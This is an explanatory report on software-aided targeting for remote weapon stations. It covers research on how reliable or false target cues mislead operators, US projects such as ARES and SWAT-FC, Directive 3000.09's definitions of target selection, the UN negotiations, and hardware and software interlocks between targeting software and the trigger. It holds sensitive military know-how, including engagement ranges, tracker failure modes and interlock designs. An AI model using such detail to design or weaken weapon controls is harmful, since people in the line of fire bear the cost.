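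Some participants saw symbols attached to the scene, with the lock-on mark directly over the target, and others saw symbols in a fixed part of the display. The scene-attached symbols made the nuclear device easier to notice, at least when it was near a soldier. But people using them were slightly less accurate at telling friend from enemy, which depended on the way a tank or soldier was facing. The lock-on mark may have covered the cues that showed which way a tank was facing, but that can't be the only reason, because the comparison included soldiers, who never had a lock-on mark.

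Yeh and Wickens then varied the reliability of the cues in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. Cues again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker with the less reliable cues. Yeh also reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) that people found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were partly reliable.

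A better recogniser may not solve this problem. When the marks are right more often, operators have more reason to go straight to them, and they look elsewhere less. In the 2001 experiment, people also relied more on reliable cues when the pictures were more realistic.

Wrong marks cause a different problem. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, a study partly funded by the US Army, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and paid online participants to click on every tank in a series of computer-made grassland scenes. For one group, the software left some tanks unmarked. For the other, it marked every tank but also put tank symbols over some houses. In both groups, the share of objects the software got right varied from 25% to 100% between blocks of scenes.

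The group with false marks was more than four times as likely to miss tanks, even though every tank in its scenes had a mark. It was also twice as likely to click on things that weren't tanks. As false marks increased, people spent less time on each scene, whereas the group with missing marks searched for longer and made up for the software's failures. Even a fairly small share of false marks led people to miss more tanks than they had with no marks at all, but missing marks never did. These problems were worse for distant tanks.

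The comparison isn't quite even, because the groups had different numbers of tanks to find. When the software was right about 25% of the objects, the group with missing marks had 36 tanks to find, and the group with false marks had nine, because the other 27 objects were houses. People tend to miss a larger share of rare targets, so the scarcity of tanks may explain part of the fourfold difference. The participants also had only a short tutorial and practice session, and little at stake. The two groups rated their trust in the software similarly, which suggests that they didn't notice how differently its errors affected them.

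This matters for deciding who should control the score threshold. Monfort and colleagues mention sensors under development that would let soldiers adjust the sensitivity themselves. A soldier afraid of missing an enemy would naturally set the sensor to show more marks, and could miss more enemies as a result.

Cues can still be useful. NUILAB, a research group that studies visual search, found that a line guiding people's gaze to the right place saved 7.47 seconds when they had to search all around them for several targets. Graybeal tested soldiers with perfect cues, no cues, and cues that pointed slightly to one side of the target. Cues helped substantially, but the soldiers did worse with misplaced cues than with accurate ones. A weapon station could easily produce misplaced cues on rough ground, where the vehicle jolts and the box lags behind its object. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes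 Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people look for one object among 48 in a room, using cues that were sometimes wrong. The title fairly summarizes this line of research, in which cues make searches faster and more accurate but people sometimes rely on them too much.

### Fitting the software to guns already in service

Much of this software goes onto guns that armed forces already own. Engineers can add a small computer to a remote weapon station, which runs the recogniser and tracker on the camera's video and draws the overlay on the screen. If the computer can also command the motors, the gun follows the tracked target.

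The US Navy's Automated Remote Engagement System (ARES) has moved between several vehicles in this way. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), the naval laboratory in Virginia that developed ARES, describes a 2018 demonstration on an uncrewed boat in the Potomac River. The boat operated out of its remote crew's sight and depended little on its data link.

Also in 2018, the US Army tried ARES on an uncrewed Humvee, according to the defence technology news site C4ISRNET. The Humvee carried a machine gun on a light remote mount, and the Army planned to run it through a gunnery course that normally certifies human crews. ARES could track targets by itself or follow targets a person had designated. Five people, including a remote weapons operator, rode in an accompanying vehicle, and a person had to press the trigger to fire. The gunner in that vehicle's hatch could also mark targets for the robot, so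 one person could choose a target and another could fire at it.

The laboratory later used this work to build a product called the Intelligent Tracker for the Army's next combat vehicle. It takes video from the gun turret's thermal and ordinary cameras. To make the recogniser keep up with the video on a small Nvidia chip, the engineers removed parts of it and used less precise arithmetic. These changes can reduce accuracy, and the laboratory reported that early measurements were encouraging but did not publish them. The Navy also paid for a study of what it would take to move the tracker to the MK 38, a gun that defends ships against small threats. Each move gives the recogniser a new camera, height and background. The losses that Eker and Lenhard and their colleagues measured in unfamiliar conditions are a reason to test it again each time.

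Two more recent projects concern the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), a gun mount that the US military uses on many of its vehicles. The first is aiming software called SWAT-FC (Simultaneous Weapon Autonomy Technology for Fire Control), which an Army team tested in April 2026 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to Barth (2026), a CROWS with this software destroyed drones while its vehicle was moving. The team adapted aiming software from a scout helicopter programme and combined it with data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun aimed at a small moving drone as the vehicle moves.

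In an article published by the Army, Barth calls the results promising but doesn't give the number of drones, shots or misses. The team plans to repeat the test with faster drones and a faster vehicle, which suggests the first speeds were modest. Barth also doesn't explain how the system found the drones or what the operator did, so the test is evidence about aiming at drones but not about recognizing them.

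The Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* covers the same test. It includes a May 2026 photograph of a soldier in Texas using a CROWS to watch for people crossing the border illegally. The soldier has no connection with SWAT-FC, but the photograph shows that soldiers also use this mount simply as a camera, and that the people in its view may not be military targets.

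The second project would add the recogniser. *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* is a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, with a deadline of 15 May 2026. "CUAS" means defence against uncrewed aircraft. Under Part One, companies would add "aided target recognition" to existing CROWS mounts, so that software detects, classifies and tracks drones and measures their distance. The main aim is to engage targets faster. Drones are the priority, with a secondary focus on "vehicular and man-sized targets".

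The requirements fit drones much better than people. The document gives no distances, speeds or error rates for people or vehicles. The system should detect a drone at about 600 metres and engage it no closer than about 100. A drone flying straight in at 30 metres a second, the speed given in the document, covers those 500 metres in under 17 seconds. The tracker must keep tracking the target despite gun shake, muzzle flash and vehicle vibration, all of which can break a track just as the gun fires. If the new software fails, the mount must still work as it did before.

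According to the document, classification should also help the operator separate threats from non-threats with as few false alarms as possible. Monfort's results support the emphasis on false alarms, although the document sets no maximum. But separating threats from non-threats is identification, and knowing an object's type helps very little with that when the type is "man-sized". It helps much more when the object is a drone over a base with closed airspace.

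Companies chosen for Part One must have a system ready for full-scale testing within three months, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition. So the prototype's overlay and tracker could reach the field quickly.

Part One covers the operator's role in a single line, which requires "human-in-the-loop functionality" without defining it. Part Three, on weapons for soldiers on foot, refers to "manually selected" targets, but Part One doesn't. A company could therefore meet Part One's requirement with a screen on which the operator selects each drone, or with one on which the software selects the drone and the operator agrees.

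## Who selects the target: the line drawn in policy and law

US policy puts a gun whose operator chooses each target drone in the same category as one whose operator approves the software's choice, because in both cases a person has decided to attack that particular drone. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version.

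### What the operator has to keep

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, where "engage" means attack. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

The directive then lists what software may do on a semi-autonomous weapon. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, and cue them to the operator. It may also prioritize selected targets, choose the moment to fire, and steer a munition onto its target. The list isn't exhaustive, and the only condition is that the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. A gun that times its own shots can therefore still be semi-autonomous, and the definition doesn't mention a trigger.

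"Target selection" has its own definition, which is the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". This is a little awkward, because software on a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets, though not for engagement. The software may mark a truck as a probable rocket launcher, but only the operator may choose to attack it, which can take just one press of a button on the screen.

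The semi-autonomous category also includes some "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. Such a missile may fly towards an area, switch on its sensor and home in on what the sensor finds. It qualifies as semi-autonomous if the people who fire it follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the sensor will find only the targets they selected. This takes careful planning, because the missile cannot distinguish the tank the operator selected from another that fits the same target description.

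Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was close to this arrangement. According to Noah Tan in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link and use their own cameras to identify and prioritise targets.

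The two main definitions classify a weapon as semi-autonomous by how people intend to use it, but as autonomous by what it can do. The Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, could therefore fit either one. According to Tan, it can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

Other parts of the directive deal with some of this overlap. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous when officials decide how to review it. Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that would have required a senior review. But a weapon whose software could select targets stays in the semi-autonomous category if it has no mode intended for that, even though a software setting or a standing order may be all that separates it from an autonomous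 weapon.

A dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge who selected a target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating troops without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes that and states that a human operator performs its strikes. Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the drone's technical abilities, because the answer depends on what somebody did before launch.

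### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. But two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and the vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before troops receive it. Among other things, they check the testing plans and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

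Horowitz said that the policy doesn't cover science and technology work, and the directive's definition of "fielding" leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. So a demonstration like the one at Fort Knox would probably need no senior review, even if the robots did select their own targets.

Several kinds of finished weapon are also exempt from the review. One is semi-autonomous weapons. Another is autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, if they attack "materiel" targets to defend a manned base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or overwhelming attack. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. Materiel means equipment, not people, though the word doesn't obviously exclude a vehicle or aircraft with people in it.

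These exemptions closely fit guns used against drones. The Marines could in principle let a turret like Bullfrog select and shoot drones by itself while someone watched, with only the ordinary approvals. The turret would then meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, which its maker already calls it, but it would not require the review that most people probably imagine such a weapon receives. Nothing in the public record shows that the Marines plan to do this.

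If the same turret selected people, it would lose the exemption and need the senior review. Even a weapon that has already passed needs a new review if a change to its intended targets or software takes it outside what the officials approved. The directive uses the same definitions of selection and autonomy for drone and human targets, but distinguishes between them in its exemptions.

### When does an operator "select"?

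The table applies the directive's wording to six invented situations. The last column is an interpretation, and the Pentagon may read its own text differently.

| What the operator does | What the software still decides | Probable category |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of three marked objects | Which objects to mark | Semi-autonomous |
| Says yes to a single suggestion | Which object to suggest | Semi-autonomous |
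| Watches a countdown and may cancel | Which object to attack | Autonomous, supervised |
| Approves five drones visible on the screen | The order and timing of shots | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves all drones in a sector for the next hour | Which objects to attack, including new arrivals | Autonomous, supervised if someone can stop it |
| Approves a tank formation that later scatters | Which tanks belonged to it | Unclear |

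In the first case, the operator makes a real choice, but only among three objects. The directive sets no conditions on how the software made the list or how much it left out, although general testing requirements apply to the weapon as a whole. If the list comes from a separate program, even those requirements may not apply, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. An analyst's targeting software could put a truck on a list, and a commander could pass the truck's position to a robot that meets every rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the list under review, but it would also make it harder to decide which other tools count as weapon systems, since maps and weather forecasts help people choose targets too.

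When the software suggests a single target, the operator can only accept or refuse it. The directive's test is who controls the decision, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous if it cannot fire without the operator's consent. If it fires when the operator fails to respond within, say, ten seconds, the operator has only a veto, and the weapon is autonomous however closely someone is watching.

This definition still allows very cursory approval. An operator who approved 40 suggestions in 40 seconds, for example, would have selected 40 targets. A separate requirement might rule this out, because commanders and operators of both kinds of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Tan notes that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, since the right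 level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for weapons as different as a missile and a sentry gun, but it gives engineers no minimum number of seconds or pictures to design for.

The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not a general class of targets or a type such as one model of tank. Whether an order to shoot "all drones in this sector" qualifies depends on whether the operator approves particular drones or a description. Five drones on a screen at noon are a specific group, and the operator can approve all five at once. If the gun may also fire at a sixth that arrives at 12:04, the operator has approved a description, even though it is limited to one sector, and the software determines which drones fit it.

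This also settles two cases that the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" left open. In Bruce Jette's example, an officer clears a platoon of robots to fire. The officer has selected a specific group of targets if the order covers only those visible in the drone imagery. The "human-authorized effector" at Fort Bragg was semi-autonomous only if a soldier approved particular drones as targets, rather than just authorizing the turret to fire.

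Weapons that attack a class of target aren't new. Israel's Harpy drone has searched for enemy radars and attacked them since the early 1990s. "Enemy radars" is a class, so Tan regards the Harpy as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. "Armed men" would also be a class, but letting software select targets from it would be far more dangerous. A radar can be identified by its signal, and few civilians own anything that resembles an air-defence radar.

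Tan poses a hard case that begins with a permitted attack. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The question is whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks.

One can argue that the answer is yes, because a commander selected those tanks and they are the same tanks wherever they have driven. If the drones or another aircraft had tracked each tank continuously, the commander's choice would still apply to those particular tanks, although trackers sometimes confuse one object with another.

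Without those tracks, the drones can identify targets only by their description. If a tank drives at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes, for example, it could end up anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may also contain another unit's tanks. The drones can recognise a tank of the right model, but they can't tell whether it belonged to the formation. The target is now any tank that fits the description, which the directive doesn't accept as a specific target group.

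Tan leaves the case open and points out that if the drones attack unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation is responsible. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator. The swarm would often have to break off, unless the commander had planned for the tanks to scatter and set a large area from the start. A large enough area would let the swarm keep hunting, but it would also weaken the claim that anyone had selected a particular group.

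### How the Red Cross and the UN draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the law of armed conflict, published its own definition of autonomous weapons in 2021: weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Once someone switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensors pick up something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user doesn't choose or even know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

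The ICRC's definition also centers on selection, but its test of what the user knows helps with some of the hard cases. An operator who approves five visible drones knows what the gun will attack, but one who approves a sector doesn't, and neither does Tan's commander once the tanks have scattered. The definition also fits an ordinary landmine fairly well, since the soldier who lays it can't know who will step on it, whereas Directive 3000.09 excludes mines by name.

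Campaigners use a similar test. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations define autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human input". A gun like Bullfrog uses both, since its sensors suggest a target and a person accepts the suggestion. The definition doesn't specify how much human input is enough.

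States have been negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. The wording proposed in 2025 covered a weapon that can "select and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that states debated few issues more that week than which functions to include in the definition, particularly "identify". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the experts in charge of the talks, reads "identify, select, and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair had put "identify" back in and changed "user" to "operator".

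Adding "identify" to a definition that says "select and engage" can exclude many weapons, because a weapon must then do all three without a person to count as autonomous. If an operator confirms that the vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks, and a gun then decides which of them to destroy, the gun selects and engages its targets by itself. A government could argue that it isn't autonomous under the longer definition because a person identified the tanks, though it would be under the shorter one.

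The text kept changing until the experts adopted their report on 5 September. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the definition in the draft report, which it called "workable and principled". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the chair on the paragraph containing the definition, dated 31 August, and a revised draft from 3 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and a rights group complained that states had weakened the definition in the last hours.

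According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in that final session that a weapon still meets the paragraph's definition when a human specifies only a category or class of targets "within which the system itself determines which objects" to attack. If an operator approves "all drones in this sector" and the weapon chooses which ones to attack, it is autonomous under both the UN text and the Pentagon's directive. The chair's explanation carries less weight than the words that states adopted, but governments will probably cite it when they argue about the paragraph.

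The adopted report also affirms that weapons need human control and judgement to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed this but blamed the United States and Russia, among others, for cuts elsewhere in the text. The final version no longer refers to weapons' design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which would have mattered a good deal to anyone checking a recogniser.

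### Other governments

Not all countries define autonomous weapons as the United States does. China argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the term should cover only weapons that operate without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once they have started, and keep learning in ways people don't expect. A turret that selects its own targets but can be switched off would fall outside this definition. A government that wanted a ban to cover few real weapons could support it.

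British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision, but it can also mean limits that people set before the weapon starts. The policy therefore didn't require a person to select every target, even before a claim in June 2026 that Britain might let AI choose targets. The claim appears in the last line of *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian report about the Pentagon from 72news.ru, which attributes it to the Financial Times. The line gives no detail about which weapons the change would cover or whether a person would approve each choice, so it isn't enough to conclude that British policy has changed.

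### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had reported in September that 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one member's objection can block negotiations.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed launching negotiations. Early on 21 November, states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such a commitment, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russian objections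 over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group of experts will now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the group was not given an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. That would put the sharpest legal line between guns that select objects and guns that select people. US policy currently treats that distinction as a matter of whose approval is required.

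No treaty currently requires a person to select the target. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, and a commander who uses a weapon that can't distinguish a farmer from a fighter may break that law regardless of how the weapon is classified. The law governs whom an army may attack and what care it must take, but it doesn't define "select".

### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes from a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that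 the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

On a strict reading, this would cross the directive's line if the "action" were an attack, because a weapon that starts its own attacks while someone watches is a supervised autonomous weapon. But the action could also be sending a drone for a closer look, which current policy doesn't require a person to select. The chapter describes possible future systems and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking.

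A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The reply includes no commitment that people will continue to select targets.

On 5 June, two months after the doctrine, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. He ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. It doesn't propose a new definition of autonomy or selection.

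The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon could meet that definition. The definition covers all AI in national security, including office software, so reading it as a weapons rule would be a mistake. But if the Pentagon copied it unchanged into a weapons directive, it would require less of an operator than the selection rule does.

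The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. Earlier in the year, the AI firm Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon, partly over its objection to the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. Under the new policy, limits on target selection would have to come from the government's own rules.

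Former officials expected modest changes. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and noted that the department had already announced an update to the directive. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for small revisions but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly. Tan, writing during those 90 days, also argues for keeping the basic definitions. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, and where AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation would fit.

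The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an updated directive, though an unreleased one may exist. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, so the public may never see some of the new guidance.

The department is building an organisation to buy and use these machines in quantity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo two months later set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the memo's main milestones, which include nominating a commander, setting up military careers in robotics and consulting Congress on buying powers, but not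 revising the directive.

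## What the fire button controls

US policy requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select the targets, but it lets software choose when to fire. One press of the fire button may therefore fire a single burst, allow the software to fire a few seconds later, or begin an hour in which the software may fire many times. Officials and manufacturers can describe all three as a person deciding to fire.

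### Four kinds of permission

The table assumes that software aims the gun.

| What the operator does | What the operator has decided | What the machine still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Presses once for one shot or burst | To fire at this target now | The exact aim, and sometimes the number of rounds |
| Holds a trigger until software releases the shot | To fire at this target at some point while holding the trigger | The exact moment, and whether to fire at all |
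| Approves a group of targets | To attack these particular targets | The order, the timing and perhaps repeat shots |
| Approves fire for a period | To allow attacks on a type of target, in one area, until a set time | Which objects fit the description, and when to fire at each |

Bruce Jette of the US Army described the single press to Breaking Defense in 2019. The system shows a target on the screen and the operator answers yes or no. The operator does none of the aiming, he said, "but you are confirming you want the shot taken". The operator decides shortly before the shot and can look again before the next press. But one press can fire a burst, and a two-second burst from Bullfrog is about 28 rounds. If software sets the length of the burst, the operator doesn't control how many rounds follow the first.

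Jette also described approving targets as a group. The system might identify five targets and propose an order. If the person agrees, the gun engages all five automatically, "but only the five targets that have been approved". Jette called this "on the loop", although the gun still doesn't fire at anything until a person approves. The delay between approval and firing is longer than with a single press. If a gun took six seconds per target (an invented figure), it would reach the fifth 24 seconds after the approval, and an ambulance might have pulled up beside that target by then. Jette didn't say whether the operator could remove a target from the list once the gun had started.

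Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objected that if a person approves a whole group, "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions". He is right that the algorithm recognises the targets and times the shots. But approving five vehicles does not authorise fire on a sixth, and this limits the software as long as it keeps each track on the right vehicle. His objection is stronger if the officer knows the five only as entries on the software's list. Jette answered that the person must see a representation of the actual target, such as live imagery, and not just a dot on a screen.

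Armed forces already approve fire for a period of time when people would be too slow to approve each shot. The US Army's tanks and troop carriers have begun to receive Trophy and Iron Fist, Israeli systems that detect incoming anti-tank rockets and shoot them down. The crew decides when to switch the system on, and the system does the rest. The risk of misidentification is fairly low, because almost nothing harmless flies at a tank that fast. The automatic mode of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, is riskier. The Navy built it to stop waves of missiles, but Breaking Defense notes that it could also shoot down crewed aircraft, so whoever switches it on has to know what else might fly into range.

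Such permission can also end automatically. Published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if it loses contact with its remote operator, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The operator of an interceptor drone from the Utah firm Fortem chooses the target but not when or where the drone catches it. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reports that the drone needs no human "outside of authorizing the hunt". It catches other drones in a net, and a newer version lowers larger aircraft to the ground on a parachute. A mistake with a net and parachute is likely to do less harm than a mistake with a machine gun, so a loose form of approval is easier to accept.

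### Who fires when a person holds the trigger?

The Israeli firm Smart Shooter makes a rifle sight called SMASH. The shooter marks a target in the sight, and software tracks it. The shooter then holds the trigger down, but the rifle fires only when the sight's computer calculates that the bullet will hit. This helps most against small drones, which even a good shot usually misses.

Smart Shooter also sells the technology on a light remote weapon station, the SMASH Hopper. In Shephard's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations*, Scott Thompson, who ran the firm's US operations, described a Hopper linked to a radar. He said the link widens the field of view and "the AI machine" helps the operator with targets. By his account, software in this setup helps to find the target as well as to time the shot.

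*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, distinguishes weapons that apply force based on sensor inputs from those where an operator sets the specific place and moment. SMASH doesn't fit neatly into either category because the shooter picks the target and sets the moment to within a few seconds, but the sensor determines the exact instant.

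Tank crews have used a milder form of this for decades. On many tanks the gunner keeps a stabilised sight on the target, and the gun follows the sight. The gun is heavy, so it lags a little whenever the tank bounces. When the gunner presses the trigger, the computer delays the shot, usually by a fraction of a second, until the gun and sight line up again, but few people would say that the computer decided to fire.

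On those tanks, the computer compares the gun's direction with a sight that the gunner steers, so the shot goes where the gunner is looking. SMASH instead compares the rifle's direction with a software track, which can drift or jump to another object, though someone looking through a rifle sight has a good chance of noticing this. Automatic trackers on newer tanks can fail in the same way.

The length of the wait matters too. A rifle that fires a fifth of a second after the shooter squeezes the trigger is hardly different from an ordinary one. But suppose the drone is weaving and the shooter has to hold the trigger for four seconds, during which someone walks into the line of fire behind the drone. The computer checks only whether the round will hit the drone, not whether anyone is behind it. The shooter can cancel the shot by letting go, but needs a few tenths of a second to notice and react,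 and the rifle may fire in that time.

Waiting for a good aim also improves safety, because rounds that miss can hit something else. When the operator holds the button briefly on a target in plain view, SMASH is best understood as an improved trigger. A long hold, especially on a remote mount, is more like approving a shot at any time within a short period.

### Three barriers between the software and the gun

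Designers can prevent targeting software from firing a gun in several ways, and the phrase "a human decides" doesn't reveal which they have used.

Designers can leave out any connection between the software and the trigger. The software may find a target, draw a box around it and turn the gun, but a person works the trigger through a separate mechanism. A serious software fault could then point the gun at the wrong object but could not fire it.

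In some designs, the software fires the gun, but only after a person has armed it through a separate channel. The US patent *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024) describes one such design. The gun fires only if three signals are present at the same time. An activation signal transfers control of the gun from the operator to the software. An arming signal comes from a physical switch at the operator's position and passes through hardware barriers at both ends of the radio link. The trigger signal comes from the software on the robot.

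In the system the patent describes, the operator decides to fire by arming the gun, whereas the operator of an ordinary remote gun arms it first and then decides to fire by pulling the trigger. The software scans an area, locks on to something and sends the operator a request, which may include still images, the type of threat, and a map showing the positions of friendly forces. If the operator agrees and arms a weapon, the software runs final checks, notifies the operator that it is about to fire, and triggers the gun. The patent doesn't specify how much warning the operator gets.

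Independent signals protect well against malfunction. A severe fault in any channel puts the system into a safe state. According to the patent, an error at the operator's console could cause an unintended shot only if three independent units failed in the same interval. This is a designer's claim with no test results, and a patent isn't evidence that any army uses the design.

The signals do not protect against a wrong decision. If an operator mistakes a farmer for a fighter and arms the gun, the hardware will allow it to fire.

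They also don't establish which target the operator approved. The patent calls it "paramount" that the gun engage the same target as in the request, but leaves this to software. Before firing, the software checks that it has kept its lock throughout with high confidence, that the approval came within an acceptable time, and that the system's state has stayed stable. It requires higher confidence in the track while it waits for an answer. The patent also mentions possible limits on the target's position.

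These checks would catch many lost tracks, but not necessarily the swap between the two men by the wall. The software followed track 1 without a break and on time, although the man in the box had changed. The stricter confidence requirement might have ended the track when the men merged into one shape. A limit on position might also have caught the swap, because track 1 was at 3 metres when the operator looked and at 9 metres when the gun fired. But a limit that tight would also cancel many valid approvals because the target was walking.

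A software setting is the barrier least separate from the firing system, because the same program that could fire the gun also checks a rule, such as "wait for approval", and doesn't fire until the operator meets the condition. This can work reliably for years, but it depends on the program working as intended and on who is allowed to change the rule. Neither is visible from outside.

### "Cannot" and "not permitted"

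A weapon cannot fire alone if its software, as built, has no way to fire it without a person's physical act. A weapon is not permitted to fire alone if its software could fire it but a setting, an order or a policy prevents this. Both kinds normally mark a target and wait, so a visitor at a demonstration could not tell them apart.

The patented design cannot fire unless someone has armed it, if the hardware works. Software rules determine whether it can fire at something other than the approved target. A maker could describe the hardware truthfully and still leave a buyer with the impression that it also guarantees the weapon will fire only at the approved target.

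A weapon that cannot fire without a human now may be able to after it is modified. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* suggests that Taranis, a British experimental combat drone, could plausibly evolve into a weapon with the human "off the loop" if the government required it. Engineers can add a connection that an earlier version lacked, or remove one. A physical change usually takes a workshop and leaves something an inspector could find, whereas an update to a setting may leave the outside of the weapon unchanged. A physical barrier is therefore easier to trust over time, though it isn't permanent.

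### The missing trigger link in ATLAS

ATLAS, the US Army targeting project for ground combat vehicles, shows how quickly a promise of this kind can come under pressure. Its full name is the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (Thubron, *US Army addresses controversial killer robot program*). In a document for a 2019 industry day, the Army asked for technology that would let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews working by hand. Critics read this as a plan for a robot that would kill by itself.

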